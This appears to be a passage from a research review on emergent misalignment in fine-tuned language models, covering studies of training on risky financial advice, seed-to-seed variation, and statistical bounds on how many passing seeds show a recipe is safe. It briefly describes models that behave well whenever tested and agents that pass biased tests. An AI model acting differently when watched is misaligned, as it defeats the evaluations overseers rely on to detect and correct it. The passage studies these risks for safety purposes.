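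This suggests that different kinds of bad data can push a model in similar directions. But researchers can compare these directions directly only between models that share coordinates, such as copies of one pretrained model. Those copies may agree because the pretrained model already contained the direction. With only one model per dataset, we also can't tell whether the financial data caused more misalignment or that run just happened to turn out worse.

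Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for runs that fit the data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They searched for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest difference in alignment score among these pairs shrank as they added test questions, so most of it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, a lower training loss went with more misalignment.

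This is consistent with the argument that equal loss doesn't determine which goal a model learns. A narrow solution, giving bad advice only about money, may fit the data just as well and still be hard to reach from this starting point. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found general misalignment much easier to learn than the narrow kind. However, Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule, not the seed, and trained only with LoRA.

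Small changes in the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers removed a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Comparing seeds trained on the same dataset can't reveal this sensitivity.

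### How much do ten good seeds prove?

Suppose a share p of a recipe's runs would turn out bad. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Seeds tested, all good | Upper bound on the bad share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

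For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. Reducing it to 1% takes 299 seeds. In seven of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, neither of two seeds showed emergent misalignment, but most other seeds could still show it.

Our estimate of the chance that one more model will be bad also depends on what we believed beforehand. If every share of bad models from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, the chance after n good seeds is 1/(n + 2), which is 8% for ten seeds and 1% for a hundred. If we were sure that all seeds turn out the same, as in the extreme form of low path dependence, one good seed would be enough to show that the rest are good, provided we could recognize it as good.

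A test may miss some bad models. If it detects a bad model with probability d, the chance that all n seeds pass is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the bound must be divided by d. With d = 10%, a hundred passing seeds give a bound of 30%, and ten give no useful bound. For a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it, d is close to zero, so even a very large number of passing seeds would barely help. Similarly, CoinRun agents would have passed a test that always placed the coin at the end of the level, no matter how many were trained.

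The bound also applies only to the recipe that produced the seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that retraining the largest models hundreds of times is infeasible. Researchers could train many small models instead, but these follow a different recipe, and the bound does not show how the bad share changes with size.

Shared pretraining adds another complication, because all copies may inherit the same problem from the pretrained model. Suppose some pretraining runs are flawed, and that fine-tuning a flawed model produces a bad copy half the time, while other models never produce one. If a hundred fine-tuned models all behave well, the bound depends on how many separate pretraining runs they came from:

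| Pretraining runs | Fine-tuned copies of each | Upper bound on the bad share with new pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 13% |
| 1 | 100 | 47.5% |

If the hundred copies all come from a single pretraining run, they make it almost certain that this model isn't flawed, but they are only one observation about pretraining. A developer who will only fine-tune this model can still use the 3% bound if the data and settings stay the same.
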